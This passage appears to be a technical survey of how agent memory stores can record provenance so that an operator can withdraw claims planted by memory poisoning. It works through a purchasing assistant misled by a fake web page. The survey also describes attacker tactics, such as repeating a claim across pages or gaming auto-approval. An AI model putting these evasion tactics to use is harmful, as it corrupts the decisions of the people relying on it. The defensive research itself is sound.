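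Source labels do not detect false claims, however, so a false claim can mislead people until someone discovers that its source is bad. Storing claims apart by source limits how long an attack lasts and how much work it takes to clean up.

### A fourth field for the source

The oldest of these designs comes from RDF (the Resource Description Framework), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for storing facts as a graph. Each statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "plant A – status – closed". Triples from different sources are easy to merge, but the merged graph doesn't record which source supplied each triple.

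Developers had tried adding a fourth element to each triple, but some used it for the source and others for a statement number or a general "context". *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust* (Carroll, Bizer and colleagues, 2005) uses the fourth element to name the graph that the triple belongs to. A named graph is a pair (n, G), where n is the name and G is a set of triples. Other triples can then describe the graph, for instance by giving its author and date.

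The purchasing assistant's claims would look like this:

| Claim | Subject | Predicate | Object | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Plant A | status | closed | web |
| w2 | Vendor B | approved replacement for | plant A | web |
| p1 | Part K | made only by | plant A | partner |
| a1 | Part K | units in stock | 0 | stock |
| d1 | Part K | can be ordered | no | assistant |
| d2 | Part K | recommended supplier | vendor B | assistant |

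The assistant's summary, d3, is a piece of text, so the store would keep it as a document with the same kind of label.

If A is the set of graph names that the operator accepts, the assistant reads

R = ⋃ Gₙ for all n in A

To ignore the web, the operator removes "web" from A. In SPARQL, the query language for RDF, a query for the plant's status would gain one line:

```
SELECT ?status
WHERE {
  GRAPH ?g { :plantA :status ?status }
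  FILTER (?g != :web)
}
```

The query returns "closed" without the FILTER line. Adding the line makes it return nothing, because no other feed reports the plant's status. The stored rows don't change, and deleting the line restores the old behaviour. The filter affects only the web graph, though, so the assistant can still retrieve d1 and d2.

Carroll and colleagues let each application decide which graphs to combine, so the purchasing assistant could ignore the web while a market-research tool continued to read it. One of their sample queries returns email addresses only from graphs that a person called Chris asserted after 31 January 2003. An operator could use the same kind of condition to ignore only the pages the crawler collected after an attacker took over a site.

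Agent memories can have similar labels without using RDF. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores four provenance fields with each memory: the agent that created it, the protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes. An operator can use these fields to isolate everything one agent wrote.

memorywire, the common format for memory stores, also has a source field, but it is optional. Munirathinam found a more basic problem when testing the format with five storage products. One of them, Cognee, does not give outside software the identifier it needs to delete a particular record, so requests to delete by record had no effect. A source label is much less useful if the store cannot remove the records it identifies.

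### How finely to label

Keeping one graph per feed adds little overhead, but to remove a single planted page, the operator would have to ignore the whole web crawl, including every legitimate page in it. Keeping one graph per page is more precise, but a page can have many authors, so withdrawing a Reddit thread because of one planted comment also removes the genuine replies.

Nanopublications label individual findings. Massari, Peroni and colleagues explain in *Representing provenance and track changes of cultural heritage metadata in RDF* (2023) that each one typically consists of three linked named graphs, one for the assertion, one for its provenance and one for details of the publication itself. For w1, the first graph would contain the claim that plant A has closed, the second would identify the web page, and the third would record which crawler created the entry and when. The operator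 could then withdraw everything from a bad page or everything that a faulty crawler created.

The newest version of RDF allows notes on single statements. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which reached the candidate stage in April, lets a triple appear inside another triple. An item called a reifier can stand for one source's claim that the inner triple is true, and other triples can describe that reifier. In the specification's example, Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell. The data does not assert that this is her name unless it also contains the inner triple as a separate statement.

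The purchasing assistant could therefore record that a web page reports the closure of plant A without recording the closure as a fact. If several sources made the same claim, each could have its own reifier. *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2* describes the RDF4J toolkit's support for this feature, so developers can already use it there.

The storage and query time that fine-grained source labels require depend heavily on the method. An older technique, reification, describes each statement with four extra triples. Massari and colleagues note that it at least quadruples the size of a dataset. They also report tests of PaCE, an alternative that attaches the source to the parts of a triple and was developed for a biomedical repository at the US National Library of Medicine. PaCE needed at least 49% fewer provenance triples than reification and ran complex queries about a thousand times faster,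 though simple queries took about as long. A named graph adds only one field to each statement.

Another compromise is to label each thing with its source, rather than each statement about it. Chethan (2026), in *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs*, describes a Siemens testbed that combines data from eleven industrial systems, including stock, production and sensor records. Each work order or machine has a link to the import that created it, and each import has a link to its source system. Chethan considers labels on every statement precise but resource-intensive. Reification would increase the testbed's 8,743 triples to at least 35,000.

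A label on a thing is ambiguous when two feeds describe it. If the partner and the stock API both contributed to one record for part K, its label would not show which supplied the stock figure. The testbed partly avoids this by keeping separate records from different systems and connecting them with 81 identity links. Its five named graphs separate kinds of data, such as product classifications and provenance, so dropping one would not withdraw a feed. The data is simulated and the store is small, so the project provides little evidence about costs in a working factory.

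### Layers by trust

An operator with hundreds of sources will probably want to group them. *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for checking what agents write to memory, scores sources from 0 to 1. An external source with an unverified identity gets 0, and one with a verified identity, such as a logged-in partner organisation, gets 0.5. An authenticated employee using a secure channel gets 1.

Under these rules, the web crawl would score 0 and the partner's repository 0.5. The stock API would also score 0.5 if its provider authenticates itself. For purchase orders, the assistant could use only sources that score at least 0.5, and for general questions it could also use the web crawl.

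*Utility Under Attack* (2026) assigns trust by the channel a memory arrives on. It treats users' messages and system settings as internal or privileged, and web content, tool output and other agents' writes as untrusted. A program can give its writes a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one. This scheme would put the stock reply in the same layer as the planted web page, because both come from outside tools. The two schemes therefore rate one of the assistant's most useful feeds differently. Neither score measures whether a claim is true, and a later section considers how far the labels can be trusted.

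Ignoring a low-trust layer also means ignoring the true claims in it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) measured this loss by sending true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3. On tests with contradictory evidence, accuracy was 100% without a trust limit and averaged 54% with one. It was 88% when contradictions were rare and 21% when there was a lot of noise.

The same researchers built a small coding assistant and planted a false web claim that a project had migrated to the MongoDB database. The claim misled an ordinary memory system every time but never misled the trust-limited one. When a true correction arrived through a low-trust channel, however, the ordinary system answered correctly and the trust-limited one did not. A trust limit, like a vote, could make the purchasing assistant reject the first accurate report that plant A had closed.

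*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that the less drastic option of retrieving every claim and telling the model where each one came from is enough. It tested agents that decide whether to grant requests based on what is in their memory. They granted about 80% of requests whether the supporting claim had no source, was attributed to a user or cited a forged authority. The confidence of the claim's wording did affect their decisions. Agents doing other work may pay more attention to sources, but it is safer to apply the trust limit in the query, so that the model never receives the excluded text.

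### Approval, promotion and quarantine

Some stores withhold new claims until a person approves them. In memorywire, a write that needs approval goes into the store immediately, but with the value −1 in the field that normally holds a deletion date. Searches return only rows where this field is empty, so the assistant cannot retrieve the claim. A reviewer compares the write with the store's current contents, then either approves it, which empties the field, or rejects it, which deletes the row. A reviewer who received w2 could check the company's real list of approved suppliers before the assistant recommended vendor B to anyone.

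Approval is off by default, and a large web crawl would produce far more claims than people could check. An optional feature reduces the work by automatically approving writes after the reviewer has approved a set number of similar ones. An attacker could exploit this by supplying accurate claims until approval becomes automatic. Munirathinam plans a user study of whether the process takes reviewers less time than approving everything blindly, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

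Stores can also promote claims from one layer to another without human review. In memorywire, a background process runs every 60 seconds by default and moves short-term memories into long-term storage based on their recency, frequency and confidence scores. It does not consider their source, and a memory saved without a confidence value gets the maximum of 1.0. An attacker could therefore help a claim get promoted by repeating it on several pages. A safer rule would require something the attacker does not control, such as confirmation from the partner.

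Promotion can also erase the source label. *Dynamic Provenance for SPARQL Updates* (Halpin and Cheney, 2014) defines what the standard commands do to a named graph. COPY replaces the contents of the destination graph with those of the original, while ADD combines the two. If an operator uses ADD to promote the web graph into a graph called "trusted" and then deletes the web graph, a copy of w1 remains in the trusted graph with nothing to show that it came from the web.

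The simplest remedy is to keep source and trust level in separate fields, so that promoting a claim changes only its trust level. Halpin and Cheney propose a more complete one, in which the store records every insertion, deletion and copy in a history kept apart from the data. Existing applications can use the data as before, and an operator can look up what the store contained before an error entered it. Halpin and Cheney acknowledge that the overhead of such detailed records may be too high for some applications.

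Quarantine, the reverse of promotion, keeps a claim in the store for audit but excludes it from retrieval and inference. memorywire includes a recovery tool that withdraws every memory that came from sources an operator distrusts. A preview shows what the tool would remove, and by default the operator can restore the deleted memories.

The tool also quarantines memories from trusted sources if they contain suspicious instructions, and a person decides what to do with them. This is useful when an attacker's instruction is part of an otherwise genuine memory, because deleting the memory would also delete the genuine fact.

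### Closing a record instead of deleting it

Ganesan (2026), in *WorldDB*, presents a memory engine for agents that keeps old claims when it withdraws or replaces them. Each record's identifier is a hash, a code that the software calculates from the record's type, name, content, internal structure and creation time. Editing the content therefore creates a new record with a new identifier, and the old one remains. Each record also has a list of sources, the time at which the system learned the claim, and a validity window:

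T = (t_from, t_to)

The engine retires a claim by filling in t_to. Ordinary searches then skip the claim, but an auditor can still retrieve it or look up what the store treated as current on an earlier date. If the operator retired w1 on Tuesday, an auditor could confirm that the assistant still had access to it on Monday. One command retires every memory in a "scope", which normally corresponds to a user, agent, application or run. An operator who gave each feed its own scope could use that command to withdraw a whole feed.

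Ganesan's hash formula leaves out the list of sources, so someone with write access could change a claim's stated origin without changing its identifier. Adding the sources to the formula would fix this.

A more serious weakness is that one source can hide another's claims. When WorldDB records that a new claim supersedes an old one, it closes the old claim's window. If the two only contradict each other, it keeps both open and reports the conflict. Suppose the store contains a genuine claim that plant A is open, and the software that reads the planted page marks the page's claim that the plant has closed as superseding it. The genuine claim then disappears from ordinary searches.

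Retiring the planted claim would not restore the genuine one. WorldDB only shortens a claim's window, and Ganesan's tests check that a closed window never reopens, so the operator would have to enter the genuine claim again. A store designed for withdrawing claims should let each source close only its own.

The measured costs are moderate. Matching a new item against existing records takes WorldDB 5–15 milliseconds per candidate in a store of 10,000 records. In a store of one million records and 2.5 million links, 95% of reads finished within these times:

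| Type of read | Time |
|---|---|
| Search by vector | 3.1 ms |
| Following one link | 12.8 ms |
| Keyword search | 97.3 ms |

The vectors in this test had only 16 numbers each, compared with 1,536 in Ganesan's accuracy tests, so a vector search in normal use would probably take longer. Loading the data took about 11 minutes, and building the vector index took another 38. In a store of just 100 facts, memorywire took a median of 37.8 milliseconds to save a memory and 40.6 to retrieve one. These figures suggest that a store can keep provenance and still respond quickly. They do not measure how much time keeping provenance added, and Ganesan did not test WorldDB against poisoning.

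### When a query ignores the label

Naming a graph "quarantine" does not by itself stop queries from returning the claims in it. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that standard provenance notes, by design, record who made a statement without affecting whether a query treats it as true. RDF 1.2 gives graph names no such effect either. Some RDF stores can also treat all their named graphs as one merged graph, and in that mode a query without a filter would return a quarantined claim along with everything else.

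Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, has a partial solution. It stores each claim with its sources and ranks it as preferred, normal or deprecated. It can also promote a claim by adding it again as a plain statement of fact. The alternatives remain available, but the developers of each application still have to decide how to use the ranks.

Vitali and Pasqual propose giving each graph a type that determines how its contents may be used. Three of their types would suit the purchasing assistant:

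| Type | Rule | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The contents count as fact | Partner repository and stock API |
| Conjectural | Facts flow in, but nothing flows out | Web crawl |
| Verbatim | The store keeps the exact statement and draws no inferences from it | Quarantine |

The conjectural type is especially useful because the system could still infer d1 from the web and partner claims together, but the conclusion would stay in the web graph. The assistant could mention it as an unconfirmed possibility without saving it as a fact. Changing the web graph's type to verbatim would stop the system from drawing any conclusions from that graph.

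Their version of promotion is called "settling". If r is the set of established facts and φ is a newly confirmed claim, the new set is

r′ = r ∪ {φ}

The store keeps conflicting claims and can mark those that contradict the facts. If the owner of plant A confirmed the closure, the operator could settle w1, and older claims that the plant was open would still be available for audit.

The prototype enforces these rules for formal inference, in which software applies fixed logical rules to triples. It would not stop a language model from reading two graphs and mixing them in a summary. It also copies the established facts into every conjectural graph. With 10,000 facts and one graph for each of 500 websites, it would make 5 million copies. Vitali and Pasqual acknowledge the repetition and suggest computing results only when a query needs them, but they did not measure the overhead.

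### Claims with more than one source

If the partner's repository also reported that plant A had closed, the claim would belong to both feeds. The store can keep two rows, one in each graph, so that withdrawing the web feed leaves the partner's row in place. A store that removes duplicates to save space could keep only the first copy and its label, losing the second source. WorldDB instead proposes a merge when two records seem to describe the same thing, and after confirmation it can list the sources of both.

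It would be misleading to record d1, the conclusion that part K cannot be ordered, in two rows to show that it came from the web and the partner together. After the operator withdrew the web as a source, the second row would still attribute the conclusion to the partner, which never reported the closure.

Triple colouring, one of the methods that Massari and colleagues review, solves this by giving each source a "colour" and allowing colours to be added. The colour of d1 would be

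web + partner

The combined colour is a new label for claims that depend on both sources. A search for the partner's own claims would not return d1, but a search for every colour that includes the web would. The method works with standard RDF and SPARQL. With n sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible colours, or 2,047 for eleven feeds, but the store needs to create only the combinations that occur.

The stock reply also supports d1 on its own. The store could record this by adding a second row in the stock colour. Separate rows would then represent alternative reasons, and combined colours would represent sources that are needed together. Withdrawing the web would remove the first row and leave the second.

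Massari and colleagues explain that ordinary named graphs do not separate what a source stated from what the system inferred, so deleting a graph also deletes any inferences stored in it. If the assistant stores d1 in the web graph, the operator will lose it when deleting that graph to remove the planted page, even though the stock reply still supports d1. If the assistant stores d1 and d2 in a separate graph, both will survive the deletion, even though only the planted page supported d2, the recommendation of vendor B.

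## How a store withdraws what it inferred from a bad source

When an operator withdraws the web feed, the store should drop the recommendation of vendor B (d2) but keep the conclusion that part K cannot be ordered (d1). To do this, it needs a record of how the assistant reached each conclusion and a procedure for finding which ones still have support.

Computer scientists developed three such procedures well before today's language models. Database security researchers wanted to undo an intruder's changes, AI researchers wanted programs that could reason under changing assumptions, and database theorists wanted to explain how a query had produced its answers. The procedures differ mainly in how they treat a conclusion with more than one source of support.

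### Undoing everything the bad data touched

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002), in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, consider an attacker whose changes a database has already accepted. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one operation. Their method undoes only the attacker's transactions and the ones they affected, whereas rolling back the whole database would also remove all the legitimate work done since the attack.

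A transaction Tⱼ depends on an earlier transaction Tᵢ if, for some item x,

x ∈ writes(Tᵢ) ∩ reads(Tⱼ)

and no other transaction wrote to x in between. Dependence passes along chains, so the damage includes every transaction that a search can reach by following these links forward from the bad ones. The database then returns each damaged item to its last undamaged value.

The purchasing assistant's work might consist of six transactions:

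| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import web page | – | w1, w2 | Bad |
| Import partner document | – | p1 | Clean |
| Query stock API | – | a1 | Clean |
| Check whether part K is available | w1, p1, a1 | d1 | Affected |
| Choose a supplier | w1, w2 | d2 | Affected |
| Save summary | d1, d2 | d3 | Affected |

Undoing the bad and affected transactions removes both web claims and all three conclusions. Removing d1 is unnecessary because the stock reply alone supports it. But the log records only that the availability check read three claims, not that one of them would have been enough.

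This caution makes sense for a bank. A payment that used a false balance may be for the wrong amount, and no one can tell from the log whether the amount would have been the same without it. The same caution is more wasteful for an assistant whose conclusions often have several sources. The operator could recover d1 by repeating the availability check with the remaining claims, but would have to do the same for every other conclusion the search had reached, including those that would not change.

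The method also requires knowing what each transaction read. An ordinary recovery log records writes, because the database needs them to restore old values, but it usually leaves out reads. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu therefore examine how to work out the reads by analysing the programs that run on the database.

Their simplest algorithms work only if nobody uses the database during the repair. Others let new transactions run during the repair, but then the system has to stop the damage from spreading. For example, if the assistant read d2 halfway through a repair and drafted an order from it, the system would have to withdraw the draft as well.

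### Keeping every sufficient set of assumptions

A truth maintenance system keeps track of which conclusions hold as a reasoning program changes its assumptions. Earlier versions marked each conclusion as believed or not believed under one set of assumptions at a time. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) introduced a version that instead gives each conclusion a label listing the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it.

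A label has to meet four conditions. Every set in it must really lead to the conclusion, and no set may contain a known contradiction. The label must cover every consistent way of reaching the conclusion, but it must leave out any set that merely adds unnecessary assumptions to another. If L(n) is the label of conclusion n, and E is the set of assumptions that the operator accepts, then

n holds if S ⊆ E for some set S in L(n)

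The system does not understand the claims and treats them as plain symbols. The reasoning program has to report each inference to it, so the purchasing assistant would report four:

- w1 and p1 give d1
- a1 gives d1
- w1 and w2 give d2
- d1 and d2 give d3

The system works out the labels from these. For d3, it combines each set in the label of d1 with each set in the label of d2, then removes any combined set that contains another.

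| Conclusion | Label | Holds without the web? |
|---|---|---|
| d1: part K cannot be ordered | {w1, p1} or {a1} | Yes |
| d2: use vendor B | {w1, w2} | No |
| d3: summary of both | {w1, w2, p1} or {w1, w2, a1} | No |

When the operator drops the web, E becomes {p1, a1}. It contains {a1}, so d1 still holds, but it contains none of the sets for d2 or d3. The same labels also work for cases nobody planned for. If the stock API turned out to be the bad source, d1 would still hold through {w1, p1}. The store would withdraw d1 only if the operator distrusted the API and at least one of the other two sources.

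The store withdraws the whole summary, even though half of it is still supported, because it treats the summary as a single claim that needs both conclusions. If it stored each sentence separately, it could withdraw the recommendation and keep the sentence about part K.

Leaving the web out of E doesn't change any labels, so the operator can reverse the decision at once. For a permanent withdrawal, de Kleer advises against deleting an inference directly, because that can force the system to recheck every label. He instead attaches an extra assumption to any inference that might need withdrawing later, and retracts the inference by declaring that assumption contradictory.

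An operator could do the same for a whole feed. Every web claim would depend on an assumption W, that the web feed is reliable. If the operator declared W contradictory, the store would remove every set of assumptions that included it, however many pages the crawler had collected.

### Contradictions and growing labels

De Kleer calls a contradictory set of assumptions a "nogood". Suppose the partner's repository also contains a claim p2, that plant A is open. This contradicts the page's claim that the plant has closed, so {w1, p2} is a nogood, and the system removes any set containing both from every label.

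For example, the assistant might combine its recommendation of vendor B with the partner's new claim and suggest comparing prices from vendor B and plant A. This would need {w1, w2, p2}, which contains the nogood, so the system gives the suggestion an empty label. The labels of d1 and d2 don't change because neither uses p2.

A nogood records a conflict without settling it. Before anyone knows which source is bad, the assistant can work out what follows if the web page is right and what follows if the partner is right, then show the buyer both. If the operator later withdraws the web as a source, only the partner's version remains.

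The price of this flexibility is that labels can grow exponentially. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets. A conclusion that needs k claims, each with m separate sources of support, can have

mᵏ

sets in its label. A summary of 10 claims with two sources each could have 1,024 sets, and a summary of 20 such claims could have 1,048,576.

De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because few real problems force it to examine most of the combinations. DeCoste and Collins were less confident, and *CATMS* (1991) presents a system designed to avoid "label explosions". An assistant's memory seems prone to them, since one summary may combine dozens of claims and each claim may appear on several sites. An attacker could make the problem worse by publishing the same claim on many pages, each of which would count as another source.

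DeCoste and Collins propose treating some intermediate conclusions as assumptions. If d1 and d2 are treated this way, the label of d3 is just {d1, d2}, but the system has to do more work when someone asks a question. It starts with the accepted claims p1 and a1, finds that a1 implies d1, and adds d1 to the set. Nothing in the set implies d2, so the summary does not hold. Full labels would give the same answer.

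### Writing support as algebra

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) record support as a polynomial in *Provenance Semirings*. They developed the method for Orchestra, a system that lets biology databases share data while each chooses which sources to trust. Every original claim gets its own symbol. Multiplication marks claims used together to reach a conclusion, and addition marks alternative derivations, either of which is enough. Zero stands for a missing claim and one for a claim that is always available.

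For the purchasing assistant, this gives

d1 = w1·p1 + a1

d2 = w1·w2

d3 = d1·d2 = w1²·w2·p1 + w1·w2·a1

The square shows that one route to the summary used the plant closure twice, once for each conclusion. (The plus sign has a different meaning here than in triple colouring, where "web + partner" marks a claim that needs both sources.)

To withdraw the web, the operator sets w1 and w2 to zero:

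d1 = 0·p1 + a1 = a1

d2 = 0·0 = 0

d3 = a1·0 = 0

The recommendation and the summary disappear. The conclusion about part K remains, and its record now shows that it depends only on the stock reply. If the part comes back into stock, the operator or the software can also set a1 to zero, which removes d1.

A plain list of sources could not do this. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers to a query both list records r and s as their sources. Their polynomials are different:

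first answer: 2s² + r·s

second answer: 2r² + r·s

If r is false, the first answer survives because the query can still produce it from s alone in two ways. The second answer becomes zero, meaning the query no longer produces it. A chatbot's list of citations doesn't allow this check, because it shows which pages contributed to an answer but not whether the answer would survive without them.

Polynomials contain all the information in de Kleer's labels. Ignoring the powers and multipliers in d3's polynomial, and dropping any term that contains another, gives d3's label. The polynomial also records how many times each route used each claim, which matters for some calculations but not for withdrawal.

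The same record can also provide trust scores. One of the systems that Green and colleagues discuss replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with the minimum. Each route is then as trustworthy as its weakest claim, and each conclusion is as trustworthy as its best route. With the MemSentry scores from the previous section, 0 for the web and 0.5 for the partner and an authenticated stock API, the results are

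d1 = max(min(0, 0.5), 0.5) = 0.5

d2 = min(0, 0) = 0

The first conclusion would meet the 0.5 threshold for purchase orders, but the recommendation would not. This calculation does not raise the score when several weak sources agree, which is sensible if an attacker may have written all of them.

Orchestra also records which rule produced each step. In an example from Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, in *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance*, the record for one row is

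m₁(p₃) + m₄(p₁·p₂)

where the p's are original rows and the m's are rules for translating data between databases. Distrusting row p₂ and rule m₁ removes the result, but distrusting rows p₁ and p₂ does not. An operator who discovered that one version of the assistant's software drew bad conclusions could use such a record to withdraw everything that version had inferred, even from honest sources.

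### Why this matches a recalculation

Setting symbols to zero would be risky if it only approximated what the assistant would have concluded without the bad source. Green and colleagues prove that, for a large class of queries, it gives exactly that result. Let R be the stored data with its symbols, q the query or set of rules that draws conclusions, and h the operation that sets the bad source's symbols to zero. Then

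h(q(R)) = q(h(R))

On the left, the system draws all its conclusions and then removes the source, while on the right it removes the source first and draws its conclusions from what remains. The two sides are equal whenever applying h before adding or multiplying gives the same result as applying it afterward. Setting symbols to zero meets this condition. Multiplying by zero gives zero, just as a conclusion fails without a claim it needs, and adding zero changes nothing, just as losing one route to a conclusion leaves the others intact.

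The theorem covers rules that select claims, combine them, merge lists or drop unneeded details, but not rules that depend on a claim being absent. Suppose the assistant assumes that a plant is open unless it has a report of a closure. Withdrawing the planted report of plant A's closure should then add the conclusion that plant A is open. Sums and products cannot express this, because setting a symbol to zero can only remove conclusions.

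Some older truth maintenance systems could handle such a rule. As de Kleer explains, Jon Doyle's system gave each inference two lists, one of claims that must hold and one of claims that must not. If the closure report were on the second list, withdrawing the report would restore the assumption that the plant is open. But Doyle's system could work with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and finding such a set could take a lot of searching.

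The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the remaining sources are right. If the stock API is wrong, d1 is wrong too, and a full recalculation would repeat the error.

### Conclusions that support each other

An assistant that reads its own memory can create circular support. Suppose it later finds the saved summary and treats it as another reason to use vendor B. The records become

d2 = w1·w2 + d3

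d3 = d1·d2

After the operator withdraws the web, these reduce to

d2 = d3

d3 = a1·d2

Nothing outside the loop supports either conclusion, but each still has a supporter inside it, so a store that checked only for a supporter would keep both. The correct solution is the smallest one that satisfies the equations, which is zero for both.

De Kleer's labels avoid this error without a special check, because a label can contain only assumptions. Two conclusions that support only each other end up with empty labels.

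Orchestra stores the individual inference steps and has to test for loops. When someone deletes a row, Orchestra first removes the steps that used that row and any conclusions that have no steps left. It then traces the steps behind the other affected conclusions back to the original data and checks whether the data still produces those conclusions. It repeats this until nothing more needs deleting. Storing the steps also avoids much of the growth in labels, because Orchestra doesn't have to write out every combination in advance.

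An older algorithm called DRed is closer to the transaction method. It deletes everything that depends on the bad data, then puts back whatever it can derive again from the rest. For the purchasing assistant, it would delete d1 and then restore it from the stock reply. Green and colleagues compared DRed with their own algorithm on five linked databases, each starting with 2,000 protein records. Their algorithm was faster than recalculating everything until about 80% of the records were deleted. DRed was slower than their algorithm in every test, and was faster than a full recalculation only when less than half the data was deleted.

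These results come from 2007 and from databases with fixed rules, so the exact percentages may not apply to an agent's memory. The reason for the difference probably still applies. Checking whether a conclusion still has support usually takes less work than deleting and rebuilding it, especially if rebuilding it requires a call to a language model.

Loops can also make a polynomial infinitely long. In one example, Green and colleagues consider a fact v that the rules can derive either from a record s or from two copies of itself:

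v = s + v² = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

Each term counts the ways to derive v using s a given number of times. In *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*, Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) consider such infinite records unintuitive for some purposes and study several alternatives. One ignores any derivation in which a fact helps to derive itself. Another keeps only the derivations with the fewest levels, as the rule engine Soufflé does.

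A store can safely ignore circular derivations when withdrawing conclusions, because cutting out the circle always leaves a shorter derivation that uses the same sources or fewer. Keeping only the shallowest derivations is not safe, because the shallowest one may use the bad source. If the assistant could reach a conclusion in one step from the web or in three steps from the partner's documents, the store would keep only the web derivation and lose the record that the partner's documents also support the conclusion.

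### Totals need more than a yes or no

So far, withdrawing a source has either removed a conclusion or left it unchanged. A total can survive and still be wrong. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, use the example of a department with three employees:

| Record | Salary |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 20 |
| p₂ | 10 |
| p₃ | 15 |

The department appears in the database as long as at least one of its three records remains, so its row has the polynomial p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Deleting the third record leaves p₁ + p₂, and the row correctly stays. But if the row lists total salaries of 45, that total should now be 30, and the polynomial doesn't change it.

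The solution is to record where the number itself came from:

total = p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15

The symbol ⊗ attaches a record to the amount it contributed. Setting p₃ to zero removes the last term and leaves 30. An average needs two such expressions, one for the sum and one for the number of records.

Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that no system of sums and products attached only to whole rows can do this job in general. Their proof uses the maximum of two values, 10 from record x and 20 from record y. A row giving 10 as the maximum should exist when only x is present and disappear when y is added. But when a row's presence is determined by a sum of products, adding a record can never remove the row, so no such sum works here.

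A store could instead keep a separate row for each possible set of remaining records, with a symbol marking the records that are "not present". It would need up to seven rows for three records, one for each combination that leaves at least one record, and up to 2ⁿ − 1 rows for n records. Recording the source of each amount takes only n terms.

If one of three warehouses sent a false stock count, the operator would want to subtract that count and keep the rest of the total. A summary that says only "45 units available" doesn't show how much each warehouse contributed, so it would have to be deleted or rewritten by the assistant.

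Totals can also affect later conclusions. A rule that applies only when the department's total is exactly 30 starts to apply only after the third record is withdrawn. Amsterdamer and colleagues handle this by storing the comparison as part of the record and evaluating it once the remaining sources are known. Withdrawing a bad stock count could likewise make the assistant recommend an order that had previously seemed unnecessary.

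### Bringing back what a bad claim replaced

An assistant may overwrite a genuine record because of a false claim. Suppose a supplier table names vendor C as the approved replacement, and the assistant changes the entry to vendor B after reading the planted page. Removing vendor B would leave the table with no replacement.

Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, extend the algebra to cover insertions, deletions and edits. They give each transaction its own symbol, as well as each row. If g is the original entry and t the transaction that changed it, a simplified version of their record is

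vendor C: g − t

vendor B: g·t

The minus sign means that the entry stands unless the transaction took place. Setting t to zero treats the transaction as if it had never run, so the entry for vendor C becomes g again and the entry for vendor B becomes zero. The operator still has to know that the transaction relied on the planted page, so this approach needs the same record of reads as the transaction method.

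A simple version of these records can grow exponentially with the number of edits. Bourhis and colleagues found a compact form that grows only in proportion to the size of the transaction and the database. It applies to edits that choose rows by comparing each field with a fixed value, such as changing every product in the "Sport" category, but not to edits that look up their conditions in another table, which an assistant might well make.

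ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, already does some of this. It keeps deleted rows in the table and changes their provenance to mark the deletion, according to its *data modification* guide. With an optional setting on, it also gives each insertion statement its own symbol and multiplies that symbol into every row the statement adds. An operator can then undo a whole import, such as that of the planted web page, in one operation.

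### What the store has to record

All three methods assume that the assistant reasons in explicit steps and that the store has a complete record of them. The transaction method requires a record of everything each transaction read. De Kleer's system relies on the reasoning program to report every inference. Green and colleagues work with queries whose rules specify exactly how the inputs combine.

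Small errors in the record of d1 would produce different results after the operator withdrew the web:

| Recorded support for d1 | What remains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| w1·p1 + a1 | a1 | Correct |
| w1·p1 | 0 | Removes a conclusion that still has support |
| w1·p1·a1 | 0 | Removes a conclusion that still has support |
| p1 + a1 | p1 + a1 | Keeps d1, but credits the partner with supporting it alone |

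The mistake in the third row is easy to make. If the assistant puts all the retrieved claims into one prompt and the store records everything in the prompt as joint support, the store loses the fact that the stock reply alone was enough. It then behaves like the transaction method, however sophisticated its algebra.

The error in the last row may go unnoticed for longer, because the store rightly keeps the conclusion while part K is out of stock. When new stock arrives and a1 becomes zero, the store still lists the partner's document as sufficient support, so the assistant keeps telling buyers that they cannot order the part.

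Missing alternatives are harder to fix than missing inputs. An assistant that has already concluded from the web that part K is unavailable has no reason to check whether the stock reply supports the same conclusion. The store can record this second route only if the assistant looks for it, either when it first draws the conclusion or when the operator withdraws the source. A database automatically finds every route its rules allow, but a language model typically writes one answer without showing which passages it needed.

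## Can a claim be traced after a model has rewritten it?

Pruning needs a record of what supported each conclusion, and a language model does not produce one by itself. The purchasing assistant's summary might read "Part K is unavailable, so order from vendor B" without citing a web page.

The case for pruning over starting again depends heavily on whether rewritten claims can be traced. If an operator can trace a rewritten sentence to its sources, they can remove the bad part and keep the rest. Otherwise, they must either keep text that may be contaminated or discard everything the assistant wrote after the attack. Tracing can run forward, where the system records sources as the assistant writes, or backward, where an investigator starts from a wrong answer and looks for the passages that caused it.

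### How a summary hides its origin

Summarising or rewriting a claim can launder it, meaning that the new version loses the source label, the features that made the original suspicious, or both. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, using hostile language rather than false facts.

Researchers simulated online discussions between AI agents in pairs of runs. The first agent to reply was hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The opening post and the later agents' neutral instructions were the same in both runs. GPT-4o-mini kept a running summary, and each later agent read that summary along with the message it was answering. The Detoxify classifier scored all the text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted text scoring below 0.5 as clean.

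Their main measure compares what agents wrote after reading clean summaries:

gap = E[t(next message) | t(summary) < 0.5, hostile run] − E[t(next message) | t(summary) < 0.5, neutral run]

where t is the toxicity score and E is the average. Across 200 pairs of runs, every summary was clean by this standard, with a mean score of 0.085 in the hostile runs. The next messages nevertheless averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones, a gap of 0.140. A summary that mentions only a heated discussion and strong disagreement can evidently be enough to make a later agent more hostile.

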